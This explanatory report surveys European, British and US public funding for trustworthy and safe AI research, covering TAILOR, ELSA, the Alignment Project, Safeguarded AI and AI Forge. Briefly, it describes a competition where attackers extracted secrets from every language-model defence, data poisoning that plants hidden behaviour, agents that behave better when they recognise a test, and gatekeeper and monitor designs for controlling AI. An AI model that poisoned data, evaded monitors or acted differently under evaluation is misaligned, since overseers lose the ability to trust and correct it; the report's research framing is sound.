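TAILOR ran from September 2020 to August 2024 under Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University in Sweden. Its members wanted to combine three branches of AI: learning, which finds patterns in data; optimisation, which searches for the best choice within given limits; and reasoning, which draws conclusions from stated facts and rules.

A hospital could use all three to plan its nurses' shifts. A learned model would predict how many patients will arrive, and an optimiser would find the cheapest rota that provides enough nurses. A reasoning program would then check the rota against the rules on working hours and identify any rule it breaks. The hospital could then be sure that the rota follows those rules, even if the predicted number of patients is wrong.

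TAILOR's first report, *Foundations of Trustworthy AI* (CORDIS), states that trustworthiness "can only be achieved" by combining learning, optimization and reasoning. This is a hypothesis rather than a finding. Recent progress in verified software supports it where rules exist, because a language model writes the proof and a reasoning program checks it. Where nobody can write the rule down, as with recognizing a pedestrian, the reasoning program has no rule to check against.

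TAILOR had a Connectivity Fund for joint projects and long research visits. According to AI4Europe's *TAILOR Connectivity fund*, any active AI researcher in Europe could apply, and the main aim was to link TAILOR's laboratories with laboratories outside the network. TAILOR and the other first-generation networks also founded the International AI Doctoral Academy, which offers courses to PhD students across Europe.

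TAILOR produced more than 100 papers in its first 18 months, but according to the report only "more than 14" had authors from two or more partners. That is few for a grant meant to encourage collaboration. The pandemic is a reasonable explanation, since it prevented all in-person project meetings in that period.

One lasting result is a free online handbook of trustworthy AI. Heintz (2024) reports in *Towards Trustworthy AI* that 30 contributors wrote it for students and non-experts as well as researchers, and that there is a plan to use its entries to improve Wikipedia. Companies had little reason to write a shared reference work like this, though it explains existing research rather than adding to it.

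TAILOR also published a research roadmap for 2022 to 2030, but its grant ended with six years of the plan left. The Connectivity Fund took its last applications in April 2024. Some of the planning continued in the *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2024), which Heintz co-edited. An association of AI, data and robotics organisations uses the agenda to advise the Commission on what to fund.

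### ELSA: guarantees and attacks

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, began in September 2022 with €7.4 million. CISPA, a German information security research centre, led it. CORDIS lists 18 other participants and seven partners in Switzerland and Britain. They chose three "grand challenges": proving that models are robust, training models jointly without exposing private data, and keeping people in meaningful control of decisions. They tested their methods in six areas, including health, self-driving cars and cybersecurity.

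The first challenge addresses a gap left by DARPA's GARD programme, which produced good tests for defences but no guarantee that an untried attack would fail. A technique called randomized smoothing, which other researchers had developed earlier, gives a limited guarantee. The program adds random noise to a picture many times and reports the label that the model chooses most often. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the model chooses that label with probability *p*, above one half, no change to the picture smaller than

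*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(*p*) is the number of standard deviations below which a share *p* of a bell curve lies, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, the limit is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16. An attack that changes each of 10,000 pixels by 1% of full brightness has size √(10,000 × 0.01²) = 1, so it must fail.

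The guarantee usually makes the model less accurate, because the model must recognize pictures under heavy noise. It does not cover larger changes, such as graffiti on a stop sign. *ELSA*, a presentation of the network's results (Angelov, 2026), lists a 2025 paper that applies the technique to explanations. Small changes to a picture can completely alter which pixels an explanation highlights, even when the label stays the same. The paper's method guarantees that the highlighted pixels stay the same under small changes.

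ELSA researchers also helped run a 2024 competition on language models. Teams wrote defences to stop a model from revealing a secret in its instructions, then attacked one another's defences. The attackers broke every defence at least once. The organisers published the more than 137,000 conversations so that others could study how the attacks worked. The competition was a cheap way to run the kind of test GARD's managers wanted, in which attackers adapt to each defence.

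ELSA had produced more than 200 papers by April 2026. It also ran a public website for comparing methods and funded small companies, choosing six from 81 applicants in its first round.

ELSA's first report, CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI*, asked for at least one more year. The auditors had listed the network as ending in 2025, but it ran until August 2026. In April 2026, Angelov listed the proposals its members hoped would follow it: one EU proposal under review, another in negotiation and a German one in preparation. A related EU project, ELLIOT, was already working on large general-purpose models. The researchers therefore had good prospects of continuing their work, but in several projects with different aims.

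### Standards for the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to be suitably accurate, robust and secure, but it does not set numerical thresholds. European standards bodies are supposed to turn these general duties into technical requirements, and the law presumes that a company following the official standards has complied.

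Standards depend on research because they can only require what someone knows how to measure. A law may require robustness, but engineers still need to know which changes to an input a model must withstand, how large those changes can be, and how to test the model against them. Randomized smoothing can provide part of such a test for small changes to images, but nobody has a comparable method for testing whether a hiring program is robust to unusual careers.

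The Commission saw this need early. In the call that led to ELSA, reproduced in DevelopmentAid's *European Network of AI Excellence Centres* (2021), it asked for standard ways to quantify robustness and for contributions to certification. EVENFLOW's *Meet the TrustWorthy AI Cluster* describes nine projects, from the same round of calls, that propose methods for standards. Heintz complained to Linköping University (2022) that legal specialists were drafting many of the EU's AI rules without enough AI expertise. KInIT, a Slovak research institute, called TAILOR's roadmap "the first step on the way to standardisation".

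The later steps are harder to find. Angelov's list of ELSA's policy work includes talks at workshops of the EU's AI Office and a study on the Act's transparency rules, but no technical standard. Advice to officials can be valuable, especially on new subjects such as loss of control over AI, but it does not give companies a test they can run.

Timing was part of the problem. TAILOR ended in the month the Act came into force, and ELSA ended in the month most of the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone those rules, partly because the standards were late. Academics also have little reason to spend years on standards committees, since universities promote them for papers. A network that wanted its results in a standard would have had to pay someone to attend the meetings, even after the research ended.

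France's Confiance.ai programme, which began in 2021, was closer to industrial users from the start. Airbus, Renault, Safran, Thales and other industrial companies worked with public research institutes on ways to design and check AI for products such as aircraft and cars. These companies already have to convince regulators that their products are safe, so they know what evidence a certifier will accept and have staff who work on standards.

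Such companies would probably pay for some of this research anyway. The case for public money is strongest for methods that all of them can use, along with their competitors and suppliers. The companies' needs also limit what they study. A car maker, for example, wants to certify a vision system with one fixed task, which is a much narrower problem than predicting what a general-purpose language model will do.

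### What the auditors found

The European Court of Auditors examined EU spending on AI research from 2014 to 2022. The Commission spent €1.4 billion from 2018 to 2020, just short of the planned €1.5 billion. It spent another €1.4 billion in 2021 and 2022, €0.6 billion less than planned, mainly because the EU adopted its new research programme late.

TAILOR and ELSA together received €19.4 million, or 0.7% of the €2.8 billion spent from 2018 to 2022. Adding the €36 million call for trustworthy AI raises the share to 2%. The true share is probably higher, because other grants paid for research on reliability, privacy or bias. Nobody can calculate it from the Commission's records, because before 2021 the Commission did not consistently identify AI projects, let alone those on trustworthiness.

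The auditors' main complaint was that the money was scattered. Several Commission departments, agencies and partnerships funded AI research, and no body coordinated them. The EU paid for three separate, uncoordinated classifications of the types of AI. The networks were supposed to reduce this fragmentation, but by 2023 there were eight of them, plus VISION to coordinate the first four. VISION's last report, *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation* (CORDIS), still described the European AI community as fragmented.

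The Commission also had no targets for what AI grants should achieve and did not follow up on projects after they ended. One team's plan for using its results on cybersecurity for self-driving cars grew from about eight pages to 117, but the auditors found no product and no sign that anyone had continued the work.

The auditors were less convincing on patents. AI grants produced fewer patent applications per euro than the research programme as a whole, and the auditors concluded that the EU needed more applied research. But patents are a poor measure of research on trustworthy AI, because a robustness test is most useful when every company can run it for free, and patent counts leave out handbooks and trained PhD students. Better measures would include how many outside researchers use a network's tests and whether standards include them. The Council of the EU, which represents the national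 governments, accepted the need for measurable targets but did not want them to create more work for researchers.

### Plans for larger shared facilities

The EU's newer plans concentrate funding more. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", large computing centres for training advanced models. That is about 200 times what it had spent on all the networks of excellence. Most of the money will go to chips, buildings and electricity rather than research, and the Commission intends much of it to come from private investors.

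For research, the Commission is planning RAISE, a "Resource for AI Science in Europe". A 2026 call, CORDIS's *Apply AI*, invites leading institutes to set up a pilot that would work as a single European institute spread over several sites. The pilot would have a five-year agenda with explicit targets and milestones, which the auditors had found missing from the EU's earlier plans. For up to four years after the project, the Commission could also object to a participant transferring ownership of its results. The auditors had criticised a weak check in a similar case, when an American company bought an EU-funded German firm and took over its intellectual property.

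In other ways the pilot resembles the networks, with jointly supervised PhD students and a shared agenda. The largest change is the subject. The call is for fundamental research at "the next frontier in AI", and it neither mentions trustworthiness nor sets aside money for it. Seven years after the guidelines, a team that wants to study safety in the pilot will have to persuade its partners to put it on the agenda.

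## Britain's Alignment Project and Safeguarded AI programme

Britain has funded research on keeping advanced AI under human control in two different ways. Through its Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, invited researchers to propose their own projects and funded 60 of them. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research much as DARPA does, started with one proposed design, called Safeguarded AI, and hired teams to develop it. AISI promised a second round of grants that appears not to have happened, and ARIA dropped its original demonstration and turned to cybersecurity.

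### An open call for alignment research

AISI opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million) from governments, companies and charities. This was a large fund for the field, though small for a government. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared it with the roughly $12 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on technical alignment research in 2024. Open Philanthropy was the field's largest charitable funder and also Transformer's main funder.

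The call was for research on how to stop AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and on how to design systems that don't try. AISI's *Our priority research areas* breaks these two problems into questions for particular disciplines, including economics, cognitive science and cryptography, because AISI wanted to attract researchers who had never worked on alignment.

Computational complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve, is one example. Few people could quickly find the two factors of 8,633, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 = 8,633. A weak checker can therefore supervise a strong solver on this task. AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* examines when people or weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones in this way. Most work that people want from AI, such as business advice, has no simple check.

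AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It judged them on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. It then gave each shortlisted team a "research sponsor", an expert who spent several weeks helping improve its plan and budget. A panel reviewed the full proposals, and AISI kept the sponsors off it so they could not argue for projects they had helped write.

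In February 2026 AISI announced grants for 60 projects, about 7% of applications. The NSF funds about 20% of its proposals, but the two rates are not directly comparable because applying to AISI required only a short outline. Researchers chose the problem, as they do for NSF grants, and the funder's experts helped plan the work, as in DARPA's programmes.

By then new partners had raised the total to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project. At that average, the original £15 million would have paid for only 33 projects.

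AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends that projects generally last 6 to 24 months, but only 4 to 6 months if AISI pays for them directly. That is enough time to test an idea or prove a theorem, but not to train a new researcher. The funding can pay PhD students, but not for a whole four-year PhD.

### What the grants pay for

One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop what it calls Scientist AI. One part of the system tracks where web data came from and how far to trust it, which should help the model separate facts from opinions. Another part proposes hypotheses, and a third checks them. These last two exchange messages in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few aims of its own as possible. Readable messages are useful only if they contain the system's real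 reasons, and the same is true of a language model's explanations of its own output.

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who study how rules and information affect people's behaviour. They and their colleagues are applying the same methods to AI systems, including to the question of memory. A developer can decide what an AI system remembers, including whether it remembers an inspection. This may allow kinds of supervision that would be impossible with people, since an employer can't make a worker forget an inspection.

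At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are trying to make the results of training more predictable. Many different sets of weights can do equally well on the training data, so two models could have the same score even though only one follows its instructions in unfamiliar situations. Silverstein and Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, and want to learn whether they can steer it toward the better solutions. The method might also make training faster. AI companies would readily pay for faster training, so the grant is needed for the alignment question.

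Stanford's department of management science and engineering describes two more projects. Benjamin Van Roy will build a mathematical model of how training could produce a system that poses a catastrophic risk. John Duchi leads a study of what data an AI system needs to learn people's honest preferences. Neither project has an obvious product, and any company could use the results.

### Money from frontier companies

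Anthropic and Amazon Web Services backed the Alignment Project from the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (£5.6 million), which is 21% of the total funding and enough to pay for about 12 average research projects.

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that frontier companies are best placed to do research that needs their largest models and a lot of computing power. Outsiders can do theoretical work just as well, and are more likely to try ideas that do not fit a company's plans. OpenAI also wants some research to remain useful if today's dominant methods stop working.

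The fund let companies share the cost of such research without organising it themselves. But contributions were voluntary, and AISI does not list Google or Meta among the backers, though both can use whatever the researchers publish.

The companies could easily have given more. CNA reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses the previous year. The whole £27 million, about $36 million, equals roughly 26 hours of that spending.

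OpenAI says its money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of "already-vetted" projects that can get grants. The timing makes this believable, because applications had closed five months before OpenAI announced its contribution, and the experts had finished their reviews by then.

The fund's general rules give backers more power than OpenAI's statement suggests. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI and the other backers may not have used this right, but the rules would have let a company favour projects that suited it. The NSF's rule for its fairness grants was stricter and barred Amazon from seeing the proposals.

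Some advisers also had ties to possible beneficiaries. Transformer noted that Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, one of the experts AISI chose to guide the fund's research focus, sits on OpenAI's board. Bengio is also an adviser, and his organisation, LawZero, won a grant. AISI's rules required it to consider reviewers' conflicts of interest, and there is no evidence that either man influenced a decision. In a field this small, most experts have such connections. AISI could reduce suspicion by publishing which funder paid for each project and who took part in choosing it.

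A company that gives money every year could influence research without helping to assess applications. If AISI needed its backers to contribute again, it might avoid funding projects likely to embarrass them, such as a study showing that one company's safety training fails. A fund with a guaranteed public budget would have less reason to avoid such projects.

Researchers own what they invent but must give the Alignment Project a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. Limits on publication depend on the funder and the research project. For-profit companies may receive venture capital in exchange for shares, and investors may want to keep some findings secret, which would reduce the spillovers.

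### The missing second round

The government announced the first grants on 20 February 2026 and promised a second round that summer, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In March, AISI still expected to hold one, according to its website. By mid-August, the fund's home page, AISI's *The Alignment Project*, described a similar programme in 2026 as "unlikely". AISI gave no reason there, but said it expected to offer other academic grants. No second round appears to have opened by early December.

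AISI's earlier schemes are not close substitutes for the Alignment Project. AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that began in March 2025 and offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security and misuse. Its largest grants are less than half the Alignment Project's average. *Grants* also describes 20 projects on how AI could disrupt systems such as hospitals, financial markets and energy grids.

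The gap matters because the Alignment Project set out to bring in people from other fields, and an economist or mathematician with a one-year grant and no prospect of another has little reason to stay in alignment research. AISI had also told unsuccessful applicants that they could revise their ideas and apply again. CIFAR, one of the project's backers, kept its much cheaper neural network programme going for years.

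### How Safeguarded AI was meant to work

ARIA started the £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 and plans to finish it at the end of 2027. Its first director, David "davidad" Dalrymple, wanted to show that powerful AI could do valuable work in places such as power grids without anyone having to trust it. A "gatekeeper" would let the AI act only if the AI could supply mathematical evidence that its actions were safe. ARIA hoped that a successful demonstration would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way.

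ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's website, explains the parts of the design. Put together, they work as follows:

1. People and AI systems write a mathematical model of the part of the world that the AI will affect.
2. People decide which outcomes are acceptable and write this down as a specification, for example as a limit on the probability of an accident.
3. The AI proposes a way to control the system, along with a certificate, which is an argument that the proposal meets the specification in the modelled world.
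4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, and the gatekeeper blocks any proposal that fails.

Suppose an AI system manages a town's emergency power reserve, which starts at 10 units. According to the model, the AI's plan gives the reserve a 2/3 chance of growing by one unit each hour and a 1/3 chance of shrinking by one unit. The specification requires the chance of ever running out to be below 0.1%.

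Nobody can simulate every possible future, but the AI can offer a certificate, a function *V* of the number of units left, *n*:

*V*(*n*) = (1/2)ⁿ.

The checker confirms that *V* is never negative, that it equals 1 when the reserve is empty, and that its expected value does not rise from one hour to the next:

(2/3)(1/2)ⁿ⁺¹ + (1/3)(1/2)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1/2)ⁿ.

The chance that *V* ever reaches 1 is then at most its starting value, (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, by a standard theorem of probability. This is just under 0.1%, so the gatekeeper allows the plan.

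Real systems are too complicated for anyone to write such a function by hand, but researchers can train a neural network to act as the function. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, Ammann expects these "neural certificates" to be important. Finding one takes a lot of computing, but checking it takes much less, as with the factors of 8,633.

Ammann would also allow specifications that compare the AI's plan with doing nothing. A storm might cut off the town's power whatever the AI did, so a fixed limit on blackouts could rule out every plan. Limiting only the risk the AI adds would avoid this problem. Someone must still decide how much added risk is acceptable, and ARIA has funded social scientists to study how the people affected could take part.

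### When the model is wrong

A certificate's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. If the town's reserve shrinks with probability 0.4 instead of 1/3, the chance of running out is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7%, which is about 18 times the certified limit. The proof is still correct, but it assumes the wrong probability. A model of a power grid would also have to account for hackers, broken equipment and customers who change their habits. Critics can reasonably object that no model of the real world will ever be accurate enough for the guarantee to mean much.

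Ammann's plan includes two features that partly answer this. One is that the model can allow for what the engineers don't know. They can give an upper limit of 0.4 for the probability that the reserve will shrink, rather than an exact value, and ask for a certificate that covers every probability up to that limit. The function (2/3)ⁿ meets this requirement, but it gives a weaker guarantee for the same reserve. To keep the chance of running out below 0.1%, the town must now start with 18 units instead of 10.

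The other feature is a monitor that checks the model while the system is running. If the reserve shrinks in 45 of the first 100 hours, when the model predicted about 33, the monitor can raise an alarm and hand control to a simpler backup.

Both answers work best for narrow systems that fail slowly. A range of probabilities covers only the errors that people anticipated, and a monitor may detect an unexpected error too late if the damage is sudden. A general-purpose AI system would be harder to make safe this way, because the model would have to cover everything the system might affect, including the people who read its answers. The method can make particular machines safer, but it is unlikely to provide a gatekeeper for AI as a whole.

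### Two cancellations and a new aim

ARIA had reserved £18 million, almost a third of the budget, for a non-profit organisation to develop the specialised AI that the design needed. It paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. Shortly before applications closed in late 2025, it cancelled the award.

Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Ordinary frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought they would soon do much of this work anyway. He told colleagues he would probably reject all the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive later agreed. ARIA moved the £18 million to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

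This was a sensible use of a programme manager's freedom, because paying for AI that companies were about to produce would clearly have replaced private money with public money. The teams lost months of work, but most of the £18 million was still available for something else.

ARIA then cancelled its next round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks. The original plan had assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, in which case a gatekeeper could have offered a safer way to use it, but companies released powerful models. Nora Ammann, who replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that an early international agreement to require gatekeepers had become less likely.

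Under Ammann the programme concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is looking for teams to build important software with computer-checked proofs of its security, using AI to do much of the work. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a central team of hackers will attack each finished system. DARPA used a similar test for its helicopter, and Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive. Dalrymple suggested starting with a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where connections that once ran over dedicated wires now use the internet.

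The new aim is easier to achieve, partly because engineers can describe a computer much more accurately than a town, but it is also a different aim. Secure software would limit what hackers can do with AI and what a misbehaving AI system can break into. It would not show whether an AI system is pursuing the right goals or stop it from misleading its users.

ARIA has also moved closer to the software verification that AI companies now fund. The strongest reason for ARIA to continue is that its tools will be open-source or freely licensed by default, so any company, university or public agency can use them. Dalrymple hopes frontier companies will train their models on these tools, because a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests. That would spread the benefits widely, but it would also make the companies' models more capable.

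### Results so far

Most of the programme's work has been theoretical. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, many of them in branches of mathematics that describe how to combine different kinds of model. A model of a power station, for example, has to cover software that runs in discrete steps, machinery that changes continuously and weather that is partly random. The teams are trying to write a common language for all of these. Ammann compares this goal with Edgar Codd's 1970 design for databases, which led to the language SQL and to much of the database software that organisations now use.

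Other teams are designing a database to store the models and proofs. Many AI agents would work on the same project at once, and the database would accept a theorem only if it came with a valid proof. A mistaken agent could waste time but could not add a false result for the others to build on, unless the proof checker or its basic assumptions were wrong.

The best-described practical project concerns medicine supplies. ARIA reports that a team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes, and chose the most promising uses for safeguarded AI. The team is now working with industrial partners. These are useful preparations, but they do not yet show that the method delivers more medicine or prevents shortages.

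ARIA has not reported a finished system that survived an attack by hackers. Its first call for cybersecurity teams closed on 1 July 2026, and it had not announced the winners by early December. A team that started then would have time for about seven cycles before the programme ends. DARPA's researchers needed 16 months to secure their quadcopter, but they did not have AI to write the proofs.

### The rest of Britain's money

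In March 2026 the government announced a third source of funding, a Fundamental AI Research Lab, with up to £40 million over six years and computing time worth tens of millions of pounds. The announcement, *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*, lists false statements, unreliable memory and unpredictable reasoning among the problems the lab should tackle. Companies already have good reasons to fix these problems in their current products, so the case for public money depends on the lab's plan to rethink how AI works instead of making existing models larger, because that research is riskier and further from a product.

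Raia Hadsell, a vice-president of research at Google DeepMind, chairs the panel that assesses applications for the lab. Hadsell is well qualified and is also one of the government's AI ambassadors. But the role gives an executive of a frontier company a much more direct part in choosing publicly funded research than OpenAI claims to have had in the Alignment Project. The announcement did not explain how the government would handle this conflict.

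In October 2026, the government promised AISI an additional £120 million, the largest new sum. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the money was in that month's Budget. Not all of the money is for research grants, as the table shows.

| Funding | Amount | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27m, partly private | mostly 6 to 24 months per project | research grants |
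| Safeguarded AI | £59m | mid-2024 to end of 2027 | managed research programme |
| Fundamental AI Research Lab | up to £40m, plus computing | 6 years | research |
| Addition to AISI's budget | £120m | not stated | testing, research and standards |

The amounts should not be added together, because ARIA also backs the Alignment Project and the amounts cover different periods. Safeguarded AI costs about £17 million a year, while the new lab will receive less than £7 million.

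HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists AISI's tasks as testing new AI systems, doing research and developing technical standards, but does not divide the £120 million between them. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes AISI only as an institute that tests the most powerful models before release. Tests of a particular model count as fundamental research only if they produce knowledge that applies to other models.

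AISI is well placed to do that kind of research itself because it has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models, which most university researchers lack. But its staff cannot replace outside mathematicians and economists, and they may have to prioritise urgent tests over slower research. Another 60 grants of the same average size would cost £27 million, less than a quarter of the new money.

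The October plans also include £60 million for research contracts on problems in health care and in AI security, assurance and safe adoption. If some of those contracts go to suppliers of verified software, ARIA's teams will have a customer, which DARPA's helicopter programme could not provide.

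## AI Forge: the US programme linking universities, companies and security agencies

AI Forge is meant to fund research at American universities on making AI understandable, controllable and secure against attack. DARPA and the NSF run it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST. Companies and security agencies helped choose the research questions, and each project can last up to a year. The programme began in June 2026 and appears to have made no awards by early December, so only its design can be assessed so far.

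### From the Action Plan to the launch

The programme carries out a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 that DARPA lead work with CAISI and the NSF on interpretability, control and robustness against attackers. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the programme's first list of research questions, quotes the plan. A month before the plan, Kraprayoon (2025) had called for similar research in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, on understanding how AI systems behave and on preparing for a world with many AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own).

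In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop for eight frontier companies, the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials. They agreed on what to study. DARPA does not name the companies. It lists no universities among the participants, although universities will do the research.

The agencies published 15 questions on 1 June and gave universities three weeks to describe their abilities. The formal request, DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), also asked whether each university had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being selected. Nearly 130 universities replied, according to DARPA.

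### How a university gets a project

*About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website, describes how projects are selected and carried out. Riverside Research, the non-profit administrator, sends a call for proposals to the member universities. Each may submit one five-page proposal on one question. A governing council picks some teams to present at a "Pitch Day" and then chooses the winners. Riverside Research negotiates the contracts, and after 12 months the teams demonstrate their results to the council.

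In June, DARPA expected projects to cost $750,000 to $3 million or more. The first round limited them to $1.5 million, including overheads but not computing. Researchers estimate how much computing and model use they need, and get both through the cloud. This could remove a serious obstacle for universities, but cloud access can range from sending questions to a finished model to examining its internal weights and activations. Much interpretability research needs access to these internals, and neither DARPA nor GovSignals specifies whether companies will provide it.

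Universities must share what they produce, preferably under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use the code and any patents its contributors hold on it. These terms are more open than those of the NSF's fairness grants, which guaranteed free use of patents only to the NSF and Amazon.

The limit of one proposal per university is harder to defend. It keeps the competition small and stops a few large universities from dominating it, but it gives Carnegie Mellon, which has many qualified researchers, the same single entry as a university with only one such researcher. Carnegie Mellon's administrators must therefore reject most ideas before any outside expert sees them, whereas the NSF's reviewers can compare all the proposals that researchers want to send.

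GovSignals does not list the members of the governing council. In its June request, DARPA warned universities that representatives of frontier companies might read their statements of ability, so companies may have more influence over AI Forge than Amazon had over the choice of fairness grants.

### Three of the questions

One problem in interpretability is how to find the causes of a model's behaviour, so that people can predict what it will do. Suppose a model labels some photographs as missile launchers, and a researcher notices that one number inside the model is high every time. The number may cause the label, or it may only respond to the desert in the background. To find out, the researcher can change the number while keeping one of the photographs the same. If the model's confidence in the label falls from 90% to 15%, the number matters, but if it falls only to 88%, the number is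 probably irrelevant.

Researchers can already do this for small parts of a model. DARPA wants methods that work on large models and under unfamiliar conditions. Successful methods would let an operator predict, before deploying a system, that it will mistake lorries for launchers in fog, and then test that prediction. DARPA's explainable AI teams mostly lacked this kind of proof that their explanations were true.

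One robustness question concerns tampered training data. Nobody can inspect everything in a dataset collected from the whole internet, and DARPA notes that a small, fixed number of altered files may be enough to plant hidden behaviour. If 200 files are enough whatever the dataset's size, an attacker must alter 0.02% of a million files but only 0.000002% of ten billion, so collecting more data gives no protection.

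DARPA therefore asks for ways to limit the damage bad data can do. One known method is to divide the data into 1,001 parts, train a separate model on each, and take the majority vote. Suppose 700 models vote "launcher" and 301 vote "lorry". Each altered file is in only one part, so it can change at most one vote. With 199 altered files, "launcher" still wins by at least 501 to 500. This guarantee holds even if nobody finds the bad files, but each model learns from only a thousandth of the data, which is too little for a capable large language model. A method that met DARPA's request would give a similar guarantee with a smaller loss of ability.

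Another question is how to test an AI agent so that the results predict its behaviour in real use. Simple testing is poor at finding rare failures. If an agent completes 1,000 test tasks without a dangerous mistake, its true failure rate could still be about 3 in 1,000, because an agent with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tasks ((1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, it would make about 3,000 dangerous mistakes in a million real tasks.

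DARPA wants testers to cause trouble deliberately. Suppose an agent loses its communications link once in 10,000 tasks. Testers cut the link in 5,000 simulated tasks, and the agent does something dangerous in 100 of them, or one in 50. The estimated rate of such accidents is then

(1/10,000) × (1/50) = 1 in 500,000.

Ordinary testing would need about 500,000 tasks to produce one such accident. The estimate still leaves out problems the testers did not think of, and it fails if the agent recognises the test and behaves better than usual. A method would be convincing if it forecast failure rates before agents went into service and the forecasts later proved correct.

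The remaining thrust, on control, looks for ways to keep AI systems within the limits people set for them.

### The second list

DARPA planned to revise the questions every six months. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* gives the headings of the second list, which has nine questions instead of 15. The list also adds a fourth thrust, assurance, which means gathering enough evidence to justify relying on a system. The GovSignals text now calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

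| Thrust | First list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| Control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| Assurance | none | 2 |

The original thrusts partly covered assurance, since each ended with a question about evaluation. One of the two assurance questions, how to check scientific results from AI systems that know more than any human expert, was on the first list under interpretability. For example, a proposed explanation of a disease may take years to test, and the experts asked to judge it in the meantime may not understand it. The other question is how to keep the evidence for a system up to date as conditions change. A certificate issued in January may no longer apply by June if the developer has updated the model.

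Tampered training data and groups of cooperating agents no longer have their own headings, though they may still fit under the broader questions about adaptive attackers and recovery from an attack. Giving evaluation its own thrust is an improvement, because a team that builds a good test no longer has to present it as research on something else.

### Does industry neglect these questions?

DARPA's first list describes the problems as "underfunded and under-explored" because they "lack immediate commercial payoff", but it gives no figures for what companies spend on them. DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), and the NSF's statement repeat the claim.

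The companies' part in choosing AI Forge's research questions shows that they care about the answers, but firms can all want research that none of them will pay for. Sending someone to a workshop costs very little, so what companies contribute is a better test of whether they will fund the work. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to Britain's Alignment Project. DARPA has not announced any cash from companies for AI Forge, or explained whether they will donate or sell the models and computing.

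DARPA gives companies at least partly commercial reasons to take part. It says the programme will raise their standing in national security, let them influence how future AI systems are verified, and bring them help from leading university researchers.

The claim is weak for the question of defence against attackers who probe a system repeatedly and adapt, because banks and software companies face the same attackers and already pay for protection. It is stronger for tampered training data, because buyers cannot tell in advance which models were trained on untampered data. It is strongest for shared robustness tests, because they, like other standards, have no single buyer.

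Companies do pay for some academic interpretability research. UVA School of Data Science's *As AI Agents Advance, New Fellowship Backs UVA Safety Research* (2026) reports that the company Mace AI is funding a doctoral student at the University of Virginia to work on interpretability and safety. One student is weak evidence about an industry, but DARPA also uses the phrase "not the primary focus of private industry", which is easier to defend than "underfunded".

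The sponsors could also give companies the commercial reason they lack to do the research, by requiring suppliers to pass the tests that AI Forge produces. The sponsors include the Army, Navy, Air Force and Cyber Command, all of which buy software.

### One year for a fundamental question

In a year, a team can build a test, compare existing defences or try a new method on one model, but that is too short to train a PhD student or develop a theory, and it leaves little time to recover from a wrong start. The Stanford team behind the chemistry program DENDRAL worked on it for almost ten years. Ending with a demonstration also favours projects sure to have something to show.

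The Defense Department still gives longer grants for related work. *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation* (Ventsias, 2026) describes one to a group led by Rutgers University. The group wants to combine learning from data with logical reasoning, as Europe's TAILOR network did. The table compares this grant with AI Forge and two earlier schemes.

| | Money per project | Length |
|---|---|---|
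| AI Forge, first round | up to $1.5 million, plus computing | 1 year |
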